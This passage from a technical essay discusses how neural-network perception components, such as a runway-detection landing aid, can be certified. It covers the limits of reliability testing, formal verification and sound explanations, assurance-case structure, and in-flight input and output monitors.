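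Longer testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which just meets this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies under test, the average wait would still be 114 years. They also examine fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. A developer who retrains a network after every failure faces the same problem, and retraining can introduce new faults.

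Simulation weakens this conclusion for neural networks. The figure of 1.14 million years assumes that testing an input takes as long as using it in service. Butler and Finelli also consider faster tests, but expect them to make such targets reachable only for systems that rarely receive inputs. Graphics processors, however, can run a network on images much faster than a camera records them. For a 95 per cent bound at 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, an applicant would need about 10¹⁵ images without a failure. On 10,000 processors that each handle 1,000 images a second, the test would take about three and a half years, which is expensive but conceivable. But it would measure the failure rate only on simulated images, so the applicant would still have to show that real images cause no failures that the simulator misses.

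With real images, the problem is instead that neighbouring video frames are not independent, as Brat points out in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA presentation. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the measured accuracy is much too high. NASA's researchers therefore put whole blocks of video into one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of each test block. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 consecutive frames cover only 33 seconds of one approach, so treating them as independent tests would invalidate even the 0.3 per cent bound.

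Testing can support less demanding targets. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, an applicant needs about 300,000 representative hours without a failure, or 3,000 hours on each of 100 aircraft. EASA does not yet accept networks at the two highest assurance levels, so the gap between what testing can show and what the target requires is smaller for the functions that applicants can propose now.

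Butler and Finelli's results are also a poor argument for proofs in particular. They write that experiments cannot show whether formal verification is more effective than redundancy for ultra-reliable systems. A proof shows that the network meets a specification, but the failure rate in service also depends on how often reality departs from that specification.

### Guarantees that cover more than one image

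Formal verification can be global as well as local. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes its classic use as proving a property once and for all over a large domain, such as every input to a program. The property is easy to write down for a sorting program, but for a runway detector it would have to start with "for every image that shows a runway", and nobody has a formula for that set.

Brat describes a compromise called Prophecy, a tool that infers likely "contracts" of a network and then tries to prove them. A contract has the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output has this property". One contract for the example network is:

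if x1 + x2 ≥ 1, the class is A.

Under this condition h1 is inactive, so the margin is 0.5 + 0.1·x3. The contract covers half of all possible inputs. The sound explanation {x1} at (1, 1, 1) covers only inputs where x1 is exactly 1.

A contract can also be useful in flight. Checking its condition takes at most one pass through the network, so the landing aid could check every frame and use another position source when the condition fails. However, the proven regions may contain few real frames when the input has thousands of pixels, and the guaranteed output may be wrong. For example, a region where the network classifies every input as "runway" may include images of a road.

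### Proving the property directly

The most serious objection to this conclusion comes from within formal methods. If an engineer can prove robustness for the whole image, the minimal explanation is empty and adds nothing to the proof.

Even when robustness fails for the whole image, the engineer may not need to search for an explanation. If the requirement is that shadows must not change the output, the engineer can let the shadow pixels vary, fix all the others and run the verifier once. If the shadow pixels can take any valid value, the verifier would prove the requirement for the line network and find a counterexample for the shadow network. Searching for a minimal explanation takes many more queries and may return a region that corresponds to no requirement.

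A sound explanation helps most when nobody knows which region to check. It would have identified the shadow even if nobody had suspected it. Developers already use heat maps for this purpose in debugging. Sound explanations are more reliable but take much more computation, so it makes sense to use heat maps on thousands of images and sound explanations on a few suspicious ones.

A sound explanation is also not necessarily relevant to safety. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) write that a car mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign poses a low risk, but mistaking it for a 60 km/h limit could be catastrophic. An ordinary sound explanation has to rule out every other class, so many of its pixels may be there only to prevent the low-risk mistake.

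ViTaX considers one dangerous class that the user chooses. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the output towards that class, then uses binary search to find the largest group, counted from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε while the score for "stop" provably stays above the score for "60". A search over 1,024 pixels takes about ten queries instead of 1,024.

In ViTaX, the marked pixels vary and all the others stay fixed, whereas a sound explanation fixes the marked pixels and lets the others vary. An assessor would therefore be wrong to conclude that changes outside the marked region do not matter, even though the proof is correct. The proof also does not rule out a change to some third class. A developer could avoid the first problem by computing an ordinary sound explanation that rules out only the dangerous class. Such an explanation would often need fewer fixed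 pixels than one that covers every class.

The fifth step is therefore too strong if it means that certification needs sound explanations. The premises support only a narrower conclusion, that anyone who claims that changes outside a region cannot alter the output must either prove it or present it as a statistical claim and accept the limits of testing. The proof need not come from an explanation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, and the detector's models do not explain their outputs. The paper shows that engineers can build a safety case without explanations, though not that an authority would accept it.

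### Assurance cases

Applicants usually combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) follows an international standard in defining an assurance case as an auditable argument that a top-level claim holds, together with its evidence and explicit assumptions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a common structure in which engineers divide the top-level claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sorts the evidence into four categories and proposes a structured analysis for combining them.

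Part of a case for the landing aid might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The network locates the runway accurately in the declared conditions | Tests on independent, labelled images | Failures too rare for the test to find |
| Sensor noise does not move the position beyond its tolerance | Robustness proofs for a sample of images | Images outside the sample |
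| Shadows do not determine the position | Proofs with the shadow free, or tests on edited images | Other features that nobody considered |
| The system rejects images from outside the declared conditions | Tests of the input monitor | Ordinary-looking images that the network misreads |
| A wrong position does not reach the autopilot unnoticed | Comparison with a second position source | Errors that affect both sources |

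A sound explanation could support the claim about shadows, and a heat map could help engineers find features to add to that row.

Images from outside the declared conditions can account for most of the bound on the overall error rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* warns that an applicant who ignores use outside the intended scope may overestimate safety. Suppose tests limit the error rate to 0.1 per cent within the declared conditions, but 2 per cent of the images in service come from outside them. Nothing limits the error rate on those images, so they could all be errors, and the overall bound is about 2.1 per cent. If a monitor rejects 95 per cent of the outside images, the bound falls to about 0.2 per cent. Without the monitor, even a proof that the network makes no errors within the declared conditions would lower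 the bound only to 2 per cent.

### Monitoring in flight

A monitor of this kind checks each image before the system uses the network's output. Cima and colleagues suggest simple measures such as average brightness, contrast and the amount of texture, for the whole image or parts of it. A more elaborate monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction is poor, the image is probably unlike the training data. None of these checks gives a definite answer. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and nobody can describe exactly the small fraction of their possible combinations that a camera could record.

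Input monitors would probably not catch the shadow network's mistake, because an overcast day is an ordinary condition and the image would have normal brightness and contrast. The system would have to check the output instead.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) argues that verification before deployment may not be enough for systems that work in varied conditions, and recommends continued checks in operation. It identifies the main difficulty as designing an "oracle", a mechanism that can tell whether an output is right. If a simple program could reliably find the runway in the image, the aircraft would not need the network. A landing aid can work around this by comparing the network's position estimate with satellite navigation, or by rejecting an estimate that implies the aircraft jumped sideways between two frames. These checks can catch some dangerous errors, but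 they cannot confirm that a position is correct.

A simple output monitor is also much easier to verify than a network, which can strengthen the numerical case. Suppose tests show that the network makes at most one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, and engineers estimate a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor has any fault, including failing to catch even one kind of dangerous error. Only a faulty monitor can let a dangerous error through, so the combined rate is at most one in 10 million hours. This calculation assumes that the engineers' doubts about the monitor are unrelated to their doubts about the network, which would be false if both estimates rested on the same misunderstanding of how the aircraft will be used. It does not require two complex systems to fail independently.
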